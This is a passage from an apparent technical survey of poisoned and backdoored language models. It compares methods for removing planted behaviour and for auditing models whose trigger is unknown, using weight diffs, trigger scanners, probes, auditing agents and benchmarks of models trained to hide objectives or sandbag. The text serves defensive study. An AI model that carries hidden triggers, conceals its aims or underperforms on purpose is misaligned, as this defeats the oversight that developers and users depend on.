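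Goodfire, an interpretability company, had more success with a narrower behaviour. OLMo 2 7B had begun to comply with certain harmful requests during preference training. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Goodfire used a probe on the model's activations to flag the responsible data, and retraining without that data significantly reduced the behaviour. Compliance with harmful requests is probably easier to locate in a preference dataset than a general fondness for Ronald Reagan is in unrelated text, such as a list of party supplies.

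The hardest test so far used that fondness. *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, November 2026) tested on the *Phantom Transfer* datasets whether someone could discover the planted subject without being told it, and then remove the documents that carried it. The figures that follow come from Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), a satirical summary written by a language model, so they deserve some caution. The test used 4,000 poisoned answers for each subject, with Gemma 3 12B as both teacher and student.

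For discovery, the team developed an unsupervised method called GradDiff. It returned four themes: British spelling, devotional language, US politics and Soviet history. These are easy to match to the United Kingdom, Catholicism, Reagan and Stalin. GradDiff did much better than the filters in *Phantom Transfer*, which failed even when they were given the subject. Those filters checked one answer at a time or looked for suspicious words, but a weak tendency can add up to a clear signal across thousands of answers.

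The team already knew which trait they were trying to remove. They ranked the poisoned answers by influence and replaced the top 1%, which would be 40 answers, with answers the teacher had written to the same prompts without the planted liking.

| How the team chose the 1% to replace | Answers that mention the planted subject |
|---|---|
| No replacement | 63% |
| At random | 61% |
| Language model as judge | 54% |
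| MAGIC, a gradient-based attribution method | 37% |
| SwapMagic, the team's new method | 31% |

A few dozen answers carried about half of the effect, and reading alone was a poor way to find them. Replacing answers generally worked better than deleting them. Replacement also helped when the team chose answers at random, so part of this advantage comes from adding clean data. Similarly, *why do naive sft filters for safety properties fail* found that for some inherited traits, dropping a small set of prompts from the training data changed little, while having a different teacher answer them removed the behaviour. Attackers can also use the same rankings to identify which poisoned answers do the most harm.

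The remaining 31% is still high, since a clean model would score near zero. Rosser and colleagues say that their methods were slow and expensive to run, that they may not be feasible for frontier models, and that *Phantom Transfer* is an unrealistically favourable test. Every poisoned answer in it had a clean version, and the teacher and student were the same model. A company with a suspect dataset has no clean versions to swap in. It could have a model it trusts write new answers to the highest-ranked prompts, which is cheaper than replacing the whole dataset, but it would then depend on that model having no unwanted traits of its own.

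## Removing a planted behaviour on purpose

To remove a behaviour planted by poisoned documents, a developer must either retrain the model without them or modify the finished model. Most published removal methods modify the finished model, which takes less compute and doesn't require knowing which documents were poisoned.

### Diluting the backdoor

*Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) describes one such method. The defender is a company that sends a pretrained model and its own training data to an outside service for fine-tuning, and gets back a model that may contain a backdoor. The company doesn't know the trigger, but it has the returned weights, the original pretrained model, and enough computing power to train on about a tenth of its data. It trusts this data because it kept its own copy.

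The company first fine-tunes the original model on that clean tenth, using a LoRA adapter to save time. It then merges the result with the suspect model by mixing their weights. To see why this could help, write the suspect weights as θ₀ + s + b, where θ₀ is the original model, s is the change that taught the task and b is the change that planted the backdoor. The clean model is θ₀ + s′. A mixture with a share t of the clean model has the weights

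θ₀ + ts′ + (1 − t)s + (1 − t)b.

If s and s′ are similar, the mixture keeps nearly all of the skill, while the backdoor's part shrinks to a fraction 1 − t. Chen and colleagues mix along an arc instead of a straight line, but for two models that started from the same weights, the difference is usually tiny.

When b shrinks, the backdoor's success rate can fall by a much larger fraction. Suppose the backdoor raises the log-odds of nutmeg on a copper-pan question from −5 (under 1%) to +3 (95%), a contribution of 8. If that contribution shrinks in proportion to b, a mixture with t = 0.7 leaves 2.4 of it, so the log-odds are −2.6 and the chance of nutmeg is about 7%. Real models aren't this linear, so the example only shows why a partial reduction may be enough.

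In the last step, a program picks out keywords in the prompt and adds their dictionary definitions, which should draw the model's attention away from the trigger. In a Llama-2 model with a backdoor in emotion labelling, definitions alone cut the attack success rate only from 100% to 98.2%. Merging alone cut it to 12.9%, and the two together cut it to 3.1%. The program sometimes adds the wrong definition. In one failed case, it gave "get" its meaning from racket sports.

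### Results against eight other defences

In four of the eight attacks Chen and colleagues tested, the attacker edits the weights or controls how training changes them. The table covers the other four, which rely on poisoned data, and averages the published results for GPT2-XL, Llama-2 and DeepSeek-R1 (1.5 to 7 billion weights). The first column covers one attack on models that label short texts. Its trigger is a set of cues that must all appear together. The other two columns cover three attacks on chat models, including virtual prompt injection.

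| Defence | Attack success, labelling | Attack success, chat | Acceptable chat answers without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 42% | 87% |
| Model editing | 93% | 27% | 88% |
| Wanda (pruning) | 77% | 27% | 65% |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 84% | 14% | 90% |
| Fine-pruning | 34% | 17% | 87% |
| Speculative decoding | 95% | 38% | 87% |
| Attention distillation | 29% | 17% | 84% |
| BEEAR (simulated trigger) | 38% | 7% | 87% |
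| CleanGen (second model) | not tested | 10% | 89% |
| Lethe | 4% | 5% | 87% |

Lethe did far better than the other defences against the combined trigger, which fine-tuning on clean data hardly affected. Its lead in chat is small. CleanGen's chat average depends heavily on one test with GPT2-XL, an old model, where 52% of attacks still worked. Over the other eight chat tests, an average of 4.6% of attacks worked against CleanGen and 4.3% against Lethe.

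Lethe reduced normal ability by less than three percentage points in almost all cases, according to the paper. One DeepSeek model was a clear exception. Lethe cut its backdoor's success rate from 5% to zero, but the share of acceptable answers fell from 93% to 79%. A company that didn't know the trigger couldn't tell that the model had lost this much ability to remove a backdoor that rarely worked.

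The chat tests counted an attack as successful when GPT-4o judged the answer harmful, so they don't show whether Lethe would remove a polite slant against a politician. Results also depend on the clean data. Replacing the 1,600 clean emotion examples with ones written by GPT-5 raised the attack success rate after treatment from 3.1% to 6.7% and lowered accuracy from 93% to 86%. When the attacker had prepared for Lethe, 13% to 15% of attacks still worked.

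### Pruning, simulated triggers and a second model

Pruning assumes that some neurons barely respond to ordinary inputs but do respond to the trigger. The developer runs clean examples through the model and removes the neurons that hardly respond. Fine-pruning then fine-tunes the model on clean data to repair the damage. But the removed neurons may also do useful work, and the backdoor may use neurons that are active on clean inputs. In Chen's tests, one Llama model had a backdoor that inserted a line into its programs. Fine-pruning reduced the insertion rate only from 43% to 35%, while the share of coding problems the model solved fell from 7% to zero.

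BEEAR changes the model's internal representation of a prompt to imitate a trigger's effect, then trains the model to answer properly anyway. Unlike in Anthropic's adversarial training, the developer doesn't have to guess prompts, but they do have to know roughly what bad behaviour looks like. That may be why BEEAR did well in chat, where the planted answers were harmful, but worse in labelling, where a wrong label looks like an ordinary mistake.

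CleanGen checks a suspect model's output as it is generated, without changing the model's weights. A second model computes probabilities for the same text. If the suspect model gives a token a high probability and the second model gives it a low one, CleanGen treats the token as suspicious and can replace it. The second model must not have the same backdoor, and it has to run for as long as the suspect model is in use.

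Another approach is to plant known backdoors to remove an unknown one. In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, Kim and Lee (2026) added four harmless backdoors to a poisoned dataset, so that the model would learn them much as it learned the attacker's. They then used 128 clean examples to train the model to ignore their own triggers. In Llama-2 7B, the attacker's triggers then produced abusive replies less than 1% of the time, for all four kinds of trigger tested. After fine-tuning alone on the same 128 examples, the rate was still 80% to 95% for three of the four. The method requires control of the original training run, so somebody who downloads a finished model can't use it.

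*Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* (Antipov, 2026) describes a related method that works on finished models and needs no clean reference model. The researchers train copies of the suspect model to respond to different known triggers and look for internal components that change in all of them. They suppress those components in the suspect model and repair it with a little ordinary fine-tuning.

### Adding a direction to the model's activity

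Steering adds a fixed vector to a model's activations while it runs, to push its behaviour one way. *LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on a trusted base model with untrusted adapters attached, whose backdoors made the model comply with harmful requests. Subtracting the base model's average activations on harmless prompts from those on harmful ones gives a direction associated with refusing, and the method pushed the combined model mainly along it. In Llama-3 8B, this cut the average attack success rate from 77% to 39%, while fine-tuning, pruning and a third defence left it at 75% to 80%. Accuracy on school mathematics fell by two points. Pushing a model towards refusal makes sense for this kind of backdoor, but there is no reason to expect it to stop planted behaviour that doesn't involve harmful requests, such as recommending nutmeg.

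In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion weights. They had in mind people who download "abliterated" models, from which somebody has deliberately removed the refusal direction. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, have that word in their names. Restoring refusal would defeat the purpose of such a model, so its users need another direction to switch off a backdoor.

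The team first built a steering direction from six general questions that Anthropic had used in its probe for sleeper agents. Steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions, so a direction that helps detect a behaviour evidently doesn't have to control it. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user wouldn't know the trigger. No single steering adjustment switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking the model.

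Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, removed a planted behaviour without the trigger, but in an easier setting. Their suspect adapter was separate from its clean base model and could change each layer's output along only eight directions. They added a phrase to ordinary prompts, found the direction in which the adapter's output changed most, and deleted that direction from the adapter. When the phrase was the real trigger, the attack's success rate fell from 60.4% to zero. Polite closing phrases also worked because, with so few directions available, they changed the output in nearly the same direction as the trigger. A user with a complete model has no separate adapter to narrow the search.

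The requirements of these methods differ a good deal:

| Method | Clean data | Clean reference model | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethe | About a tenth of the training data, or a substitute | The original pretrained model | Weights |
| Fine-pruning | Yes | No | Weights |
| BEEAR | Yes | No | Weights |
| CleanGen | No | A second model, at every use | Next-token probabilities |
| Kim and Lee's known backdoors | 128 examples | No | Weights and the original training run |
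| Huo and colleagues' steering | Small sets of harmful and harmless prompts | The base model | Activations |

### Checking that the backdoor has gone

Researchers measured these success rates by testing triggers they had planted themselves. A real defender usually can't run that test because they don't know the trigger. In *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, some techniques could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably revealed its backdoor. Qin, Hua and colleagues could find the trigger from a known planted action in toy models, but not in more realistic ones.

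To test a removal method, a developer could plant a test backdoor in a copy of the model, apply the method, and see whether the test backdoor disappears. This would catch a useless method, but success would be weak evidence that the method removes the real backdoor. In Kim and Lee's experiments, plain fine-tuning cut the backdoor's success rate from 84% to 2% when the trigger was a style of writing, but only from 96% to 91% when it was an inserted sentence. A developer who had tested only with the style trigger would have wrongly trusted fine-tuning to remove a backdoor triggered by an inserted sentence.

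Even a rate of zero on the right trigger doesn't prove that a backdoor is gone. In the Llama models trained to talk like pirates, Fu and Gao's deletion brought the rate to zero, but brief retraining then restored the backdoor faster than a clean model could learn it. Removing dangerous knowledge seems to raise the same problem. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested appear to hide such knowledge instead of removing it.

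The check on normal ability can also mislead. Harabor and colleagues warn that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to written answers. Chen found a similar problem with pruning. After pruning with Wanda, a DeepSeek model still labelled emotions correctly 93% of the time, as it had before, but in a DeepSeek chat model the same method reduced acceptable answers from 74% to 14%. Kim and Lee did score written answers, and their treated Qwen3-8B models handled 77% to 81% of instructions properly, against 90% for a model never trained on poisoned data. A developer should therefore have somebody, or at least another model, read full answers to the kind of request the model will get in use.

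### Returning to an earlier checkpoint

A developer can remove a planted behaviour by returning to a checkpoint saved before the model trained on the poisoned data. Those weights can't contain anything the model learned from that data, so the developer doesn't need to know the trigger to be sure the behaviour is gone. The simplest case is a poisoned adapter on a clean base model. Deleting the adapter restores the base model exactly, but also removes the skill the adapter added.

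In other cases, the developer needs a saved copy of the weights from each stage, some protection against anyone altering those copies, and a record of which data went into every later stage and who supplied it. To get the lost abilities back, they also need the training code and settings, and they have to repeat all the training that came after the checkpoint. For Instella-MoE, they would have to repeat preference training and reinforcement learning if the poison was among the preference pairs, and most of pretraining as well if it was in the web text.

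The company in Chen's scenario could fine-tune the original model again, because it kept that model and all its data. Clean fine-tuning of Llama-2 took Chen's team between two and a half and four hours, compared with about half an hour for Lethe's training. Fine-tuning the original model again should take about as long on the same data, so Lethe would save the company a few hours of computing but leave lasting doubt about its model. The company could also use the clean model it trained on a tenth of the data. Chen and colleagues don't report how well that model does by itself, so it's hard to say how much ability the merging adds.

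The developer must also know when the poison entered. A developer who knows the trigger could test each saved checkpoint and go back to the last one that behaves well. But this test can miss a backdoor like the one in Hu and colleagues' agents, which in some training runs was easy to miss until after SFT. The developer might then assume the base model is clean, retrain from it, and produce the same backdoor again. It is safer to use the data records to choose the checkpoint, and to go back further than seems necessary.

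Sometimes no clean checkpoint is available. A company that builds on published weights can restore the version it downloaded but nothing earlier, which doesn't help if those weights were already poisoned. Customers of a fine-tuning service may never see the weights. Smaller developers may have deleted old checkpoints to save storage, or may have no record of which supplier's data they used. They all have to choose between trying to remove the behaviour from the model and replacing the model with one from another source.

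A clean checkpoint is also of little use if the developer then trains it on the same poisoned data. Filtering may not be enough, since Rosser and colleagues cite work in which political censorship and a tendency to blackmail passed to a student model even after researchers removed the documents that obviously showed them. If the developer can't tell which examples are poisoned, they may have to leave out everything from the suspect supplier and accept a somewhat less capable model until they find a replacement.

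## Auditing a model when the trigger is unknown

Developers return to a clean checkpoint only when they suspect a problem. A well-made backdoor gives them no reason to suspect one, and more testing helps less than one might expect.

### What a clean test result rules out

Suppose the cookery website's staff test its model on 300 questions chosen at random from those visitors ask, and every answer is fine. If the true rate of bad answers were r, the chance of 300 good answers in a row would be (1 − r)^300. That chance is 5% when r is about 1%, so the staff can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. More generally, if n such tests find no bad answers, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n.

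The bound applies only to questions like those tested. If the staff had taken all 300 from a quiz about pastry, they would have learned nothing about copper pans. And a rate below 1% can still hide a serious fault. Say that 1 prompt in 1,000 contains the cue and the model goes wrong on 22% of those, about the rate for GPT-4o under a coding cue after training on 20% insecure code. A random test then has a 0.022% chance of exposing the fault, and 1,000 tests have a chance of

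1 − (1 − 0.00022)^1000 ≈ 20%

of showing it even once. To raise that chance to 95%, the staff would need about 13,600 tests, and they would then have to notice some three bad answers among them. If they knew the cue and put it in every prompt, a dozen tests would do. And if the trigger is a string of rare tokens that no visitor ever types, random tests will never find it.

An auditor who does not know the trigger has to search for inputs that resemble it, or look for traces that the planted behaviour leaves when the trigger is absent.

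### Agents that read the training data

A company that runs a fine-tuning service is well placed to audit a model because it holds the customer's dataset and the model from before and after training. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) tested what an AI agent, Claude Sonnet 4, could do with this access. The agent could read training examples, get another model's summary of the whole dataset, question the original and fine-tuned models, run Python, and run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests. It could also adapt the benchmark to an attack it suspected, for instance by adding a possible trigger to every request. It then gave the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

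The agent audited eight malicious fine-tunes and five harmless ones, 20 times each with every set of tools. The malicious fine-tunes included harmful requests written in cipher, insecure code with and without a trigger, number lists from a misaligned teacher, and a dataset in which only 1% of the examples were harmful. The table gives the share of audits of malicious fine-tunes that scored above a threshold set to allow a false-alarm rate of 0% or 1%.

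| What the agent could use | Detected, no false alarms | Detected, 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% |
| Standard benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| Training data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% |
| Training data, questions and adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% |

The agent found almost nothing when it could only question the model, because it didn't know what to ask. The training data contained the missing cue. In one audit, the agent worked out a cipher from three training examples and used it to encode a harmful request. The original model couldn't make sense of the message, while the fine-tuned one gave a harmful answer in the same cipher.

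With all its tools, the agent caught each attack in at least one of 20 tries. It did worst on the number lists, which is consistent with subliminal learning being hard to find by reading the data. Mixing poison with ordinary data also made the audit harder. The agent missed the dataset with 1% harmful examples until it had a summary of the whole dataset, since an agent that reads only a few dozen lines will probably miss the harmful ones.

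The 1% false alarm rate is less reliable than it looks because it represents a single audit out of the 100 run on harmless models with each set of tools. To avoid that false alarm too, the team would have had to raise the threshold so far that detection with all tools fell from 56.2% to 6.2%. The 100 audits also covered only five models, which the team had chosen partly because they were difficult. Some of the alarms pointed to real weaknesses, which an agent that is good at finding them will find even in harmless models. A model fine-tuned on Kashmiri, a language with little training data, did sometimes fail to refuse harmful requests, and even training on the ordinary Alpaca data can weaken refusals.

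A 1% false alarm rate matters more the rarer attacks are. If 50 of 10,000 fine-tuning jobs are malicious, the agent with all tools would flag about 28 of them, along with about 100 harmless ones. Roughly four out of five flagged customers would have done nothing wrong, so the company could use the score to choose which jobs a person should examine, but not to ban customers automatically.

When one agent pooled the reports of ten others, using only the training data and questions, it detected 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single agent. Claude Sonnet 4 is well behind current models, which could probably do better at these audits, but attackers can use better models too.

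### Comparing a model with its parent

Somebody who has the weights but not the data can look for what fine-tuning changed. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text through a model before and after fine-tuning and recorded the activations at a middle layer. For each of the first five token positions j, they calculated

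d_j = average of (activation after fine-tuning − activation before).

Averaging over so many texts cancels the differences specific to each text and leaves what fine-tuning added to all of them. The team found which words the averaged difference, d_j, made most likely, and also added d_j to the model's activations while it generated text. For a model that had acquired a preference for cats from fine-tuning on lists of numbers, the words included "cat" and "kitty". With d_j added, that model answered a request for a joke about a barista with a line about cats.

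They gave these clues to a GPT-5 agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had been fine-tuned for. With five questions, the agent identified the broad purpose of 91% of the models. An agent without the clues identified 39%, even with 50 questions. The team didn't measure false alarms, since every model in the test had something to find.

Minder and colleagues stress that these were easy cases. Every fine-tuning example in such a model shares one subject, so the model can reduce its loss by representing that subject whatever the input, and the trace is a kind of overfitting. Adding one ordinary document for every ten about a false fact made the trace much weaker. With equal amounts of both, the agents on average failed to identify the purpose of the fine-tuning in every setting. In some models, the mixing also weakened the planted belief itself. Ordinary chat training left little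 or no readable trace. An attacker's 50 examples among 10,000 would be far more diluted than anything in the successful tests.

None of the 33 models had a conventional backdoor either. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, filled that gap with five backdoors in a Qwen model of 4 billion weights. One made the model bring up whales, for example. They compared activations and output probabilities, and also the weights themselves. If W_p is one of the parent's weight matrices and W_s is the suspect's, the difference can be split up as

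W_s − W_p = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each v is a pattern in the layer's internal activity, the corresponding u is the direction the layer now adds to the model's activations when that pattern occurs, and σ is the strength of the effect. The team took the few strongest directions in each layer and translated them into words. This doesn't require a prompt containing the trigger, because the backdoor is in the weights even when the trigger is absent.

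The best version put a word related to the planted behaviour among its first ten in 11 of 12 settings, but the researchers knew which word to look for. An auditor without that knowledge would have to read sixteen word lists for every layer and notice that words about whales were out of place. The trigger also appeared in a large share of the training examples, half for one backdoor and a fifth for the whale one. No single method withstood every attempt at evasion.

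The most useful addition was a set of control models trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One method searched the weight changes for the trigger and ranked the correct string first or second in several backdoored models. It ranked that string just as high in the controls, where the string had no effect. The method had found a string that fine-tuning taught the model to notice. An auditor can investigate such a string further, but finding it doesn't prove there is a backdoor. Earlier comparisons used only the parent model, so they couldn't have revealed this problem.

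Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*) tested a method for when the model the suspect was fine-tuned from isn't available. They fine-tuned a public model to imitate the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The imitation can't learn the hidden behaviour from these prompts, so it should differ most from the suspect on prompts close to the trigger. They ranked 518 groups of test prompts by the size of this difference and scored the top ten, with 1 as a perfect ranking. The ranking scored 0.74 for a backdoor triggered by enthusiasm for Harry Potter and 0.34 for one triggered by a fixed string. Random rankings scored about 0.01 for both.

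About 5% of the data the researchers used to train their own backdoors contained the trigger, and 90% was ordinary instructions, so this method has passed a fairer test of mixed data than most methods have. However, the researchers added a few groups close to the triggers by hand, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. That seems reasonable for a trigger like Harry Potter, but less so for a narrow one.

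### Reconstructing the trigger

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Microsoft researchers Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) try to recover the trigger from the suspect model alone, with no training data, parent model or further training. Their scanner relies on language models memorising some of their training examples. It generates text from the model 510 times, using an almost empty prompt and different sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner then collects the phrases that recur in this text and tests each as a possible trigger.

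For a candidate x, it measures three things over a few ordinary prompts and adds them up with fixed weightings:

L(x) = w₁A + w₂H + w₃B.

A is how much the model's processing of the rest of the prompt depends on the candidate trigger, H is how unpredictable the output is, and B is how probable the model's normal answer remains. A real trigger tends to lower all three, because the model processes it almost separately from the question and switches to a narrow planted response. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals and checks whether any of them changes the model's answers.

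It detected 36 of 41 models that repeated a fixed insult when triggered, and five of six that wrote insecure code. In one of the code models, the string it found looked nothing like the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Inexact triggers often work, which makes the auditor's search easier. In the smallest model, a single token of the real trigger was enough to set off the behaviour about half the time.

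The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so small a sample, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. The last step also needs a way to recognise a changed answer. The team had built one for repeated text and one for security holes, but detecting a politely worded bias against a politician would need another.

Most of the test backdoors were again easy ones, with a fixed trigger and a fixed reply. Haselhorst and colleagues looked for memorised poison in a model they had backdoored themselves and found only weak evidence of it. This may be because their poison was a small share of varied data, which made the model less likely to memorise it word for word, but they didn't test this. Triggers defined by meaning, such as a date in the future, are harder still to find, because the leaked text may not repeat any particular phrase. Qin and colleagues looked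 for triggers of this kind, but their method worked only on toy models.

### Probes on internal activity

A probe computes a score from a model's activations on a prompt. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* (April 2024) applied one to the models from the sleeper agent study. The researchers recorded a model's activations on two short texts that asked whether it was a helpful AI, one with the answer "yes" and the other with "no". They subtracted one set of activations from the other to get a direction. They then scored each new prompt by taking the dot product of this direction with the model's activations on the prompt, before it had written anything.

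The scores separated prompts that would set off the backdoor from those that wouldn't, with an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. It doesn't give the false alarm rate, which depends on where the developer sets the threshold. The same probe didn't separate the prompts in the original Claude 2 model, so it wasn't just reacting to the year in the prompt.

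But the best of 1,000 random directions also reached 95.3%, without any reference to danger or helpfulness. The team found that the difference between triggered and normal coding questions was the largest single source of variation in the activations at some layers, so nearly any reasonable method would have detected it. They warned that their way of planting the backdoor might have made the difference so large. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* likewise suggests that these models may have been too simple a test.

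Later work supports the finding that triggers are easy to detect in a model's internals, at least when the trigger is a fixed string. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers planted triggers that made models with 1 and 8 billion weights switch from English to French or German, and internal features separated triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly. However, the researchers selected those features using triggered prompts, which an auditor wouldn't have. We can't tell from either study how well a probe would work on a backdoor learned from a few dozen examples in a large, varied dataset.

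A probe also can't detect a trigger that nobody enters. It is better suited to monitoring a model in use, where it would be run on the attacker's prompt when it arrived. False alarms become a problem in a large service, because a false alarm rate of 1% on a million prompts a day would produce about 10,000 of them daily.

### Blind exercises and a benchmark for auditing tools

In all these studies the researchers knew what they had planted. In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a blind test, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the reward model that scored its answers and to conceal that aim, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The 2025 study introduced a technique that later audits have adopted, in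 which the auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of its own. These messages may contain information that the model has learned to leave out of its replies as the assistant.

The exercise showed that people can find a hidden aim without knowing it beforehand. It provides little evidence about false alarms, since the teams' model really was misaligned, and four teams are too few for a meaningful success rate. In a later exercise by the UK AI Security Institute, however, one team trained models to do badly on tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and another team tried to identify those models. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the ten detection methods worked reliably.

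People can take part in such an exercise only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri's team therefore replaced them with an AI agent and built 56 models for it to investigate. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests, and was trained not to confess it. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, makes ten guesses at the end and succeeds if at least one is correct.

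| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a second model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a second model | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of the answer, with a second model | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automatic testing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

Some tools made the agent perform worse. For example, models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these. Tools that examine the model's internals performed worse than the best prompting tools. Even when one of them pointed to the right subject, the agent often failed to turn that into a correct guess.

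In one behaviour that closely resembles a backdoor, the model gives only praise to people who work at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting with the model. When it had the model write users' messages instead, the imaginary users repeatedly mentioned that they worked at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on two of the models. As with Microsoft's scanner, the model revealed the trigger because it had memorised the kind of input it was trained on.

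The agent's success depended heavily on how the models had been trained. Averaged over all tools, it succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and 22.2% of the time on the hardest group. The hardest group had learned from examples of the behaviour, mixed half and half with ordinary conversations, and had received stronger training against confession. On that group, no tool improved on plain chat by more than about two percentage points. Poisoned fine-tuning data also consists of examples, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to auditing poisoned models. *How to train your model organism* (2026) similarly found that an auditing agent detected planted social biases more often in models that talked about them more readily, with a correlation of 0.79.

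Shenoy and colleagues report the highest score among these studies, 59%. They planted known behaviours in several hundred copies of a model and trained a single adapter that makes any of them describe what it has learned. The next-best tool in their comparison scored 53%, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their own best tool, so the adapter's lead may be negligible. The adapter did better in cases where other methods had failed. For models that comply with harmful requests in cipher, it led to the right diagnosis 57.8% of the time without anyone reading the training data. It reported some kind of sandbagging in 33.0% of answers from the UK institute's sandbagging models, but also in 15.8% of answers from models that don't sandbag, so an auditor would have to allow for many false positives. *WaXup* (2026) has since improved on a baseline of this kind for the smaller Qwen versions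 of the benchmark's models.

AuditBench has no harmless models, so its scores don't measure how often an agent raises false alarms. An agent that reported something sinister about every model would not be penalised for doing so.

### Testing for a suspected behaviour without its trigger

An auditor who can name a behaviour to worry about has another option. In the removal experiments, brief retraining brought a suppressed backdoor back faster than a clean model could learn it. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, turned this effect into a test. They fine-tune the suspect on open examples of the behaviour, without the trigger, but let the training change only a small fraction p of the weights. They then compare the result with training that can change all of them:

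R = (behaviour after training a fraction p) / (behaviour after training everything).

If the behaviour is already in the model, a small change should bring it out, and R will be high. The five planted behaviours included leaving out safety warnings when nobody would review the answer. Ten kinds of prompting attack couldn't tell models with these behaviours from clean ones, but training about 5% of the weights could.

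The method also worked on behaviour nobody had planted. A large search by other researchers had found prompts that make Qwen3.6-35B-A3B pretend to have run code, but none that make it rage at the user or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of an adapter's weights in training, R was 0.64 for pretending to have run code and zero for the other two behaviours. The method needs a clean model or some unrelated behaviours for comparison, and the team hasn't yet tried it in a realistic audit. It would help the cookery site's staff if they suspected product placement, but not if they had no idea what to look for.

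### An order for the audit

The cookery site's audit should begin before training, with a record of where every dataset and set of weights came from and which training stage used it. When no false alarms were allowed, Egler's agents caught almost no attacks without reading the data, and a developer can't read data they have lost track of. The staff should also scan any downloaded model file for ordinary malware because, as Microsoft points out, an attacker can hide code in the file that runs as soon as someone loads it.

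Developers should save a checkpoint before each fine-tuning stage so that they can return to it or compare it with the model that stage produces. A public base model is less useful for comparison because the differences would include the effects of all their fine-tuning since then.

After training, the staff should test the model with cues drawn from the data. They can list whatever sets some examples apart, such as a supplier's template, a recurring name, a system prompt or a kind of kitchenware, and add each to ordinary questions. A dozen questions per cue are enough for a fault as strong as the 22% one. Testing 200 cues would therefore take 2,400 tests, far fewer than the 13,600 random ones, and would include cues that visitors seldom use. For a fault as weak as 0.41%, the rate under the coding cue after 10,000 benign examples, a 95% chance of seeing one bad answer takes about 730 tests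 per cue. The staff should also ask the same questions without the cue, and repeat any suspicious result with new questions, since some of the 200 cues will look bad by chance. These tests will still miss a trigger that needs two cues at once.

The next step is to compare the model with its parent, which can suggest subjects that nobody thought to put on the list. If "nutmeg" stands out in the weight changes of a model that was supposed to learn about wine, the staff have a new behaviour to test for. To judge whether the change is suspicious, they can train a control model on the same questions with answers from a source they trust. Finding nothing is weak evidence that the model is clean, because mixing in ordinary data quickly hid the traces in Minder's models.

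Auditors should repeat the whole audit after every training stage and every merge, because some planted behaviour appears only after later fine-tuning, even on clean data. Li and colleagues also found that a defence designed for one stage seldom works against attacks from another. Auditing early matters too, because clean training can stop a backdoor from firing accidentally before it removes the backdoor itself. The backdoor may therefore be easiest to catch in the first checkpoint after the poisoning. Staff should also keep the audit questions out of the training data, because a model trained on them may only have learned to pass the audit.

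Someone who downloads a finished model can do only part of this. Without the fine-tuning data they can't draw up a list of cues, but they can run a trigger scanner, compare the weights with those of the public model it was fine-tuned from, if there is one, and have the model write users' messages to see what sort of user it predicts. If the model will handle passwords or run commands, they should also limit what it can access, because this kind of audit could easily miss a backdoor.
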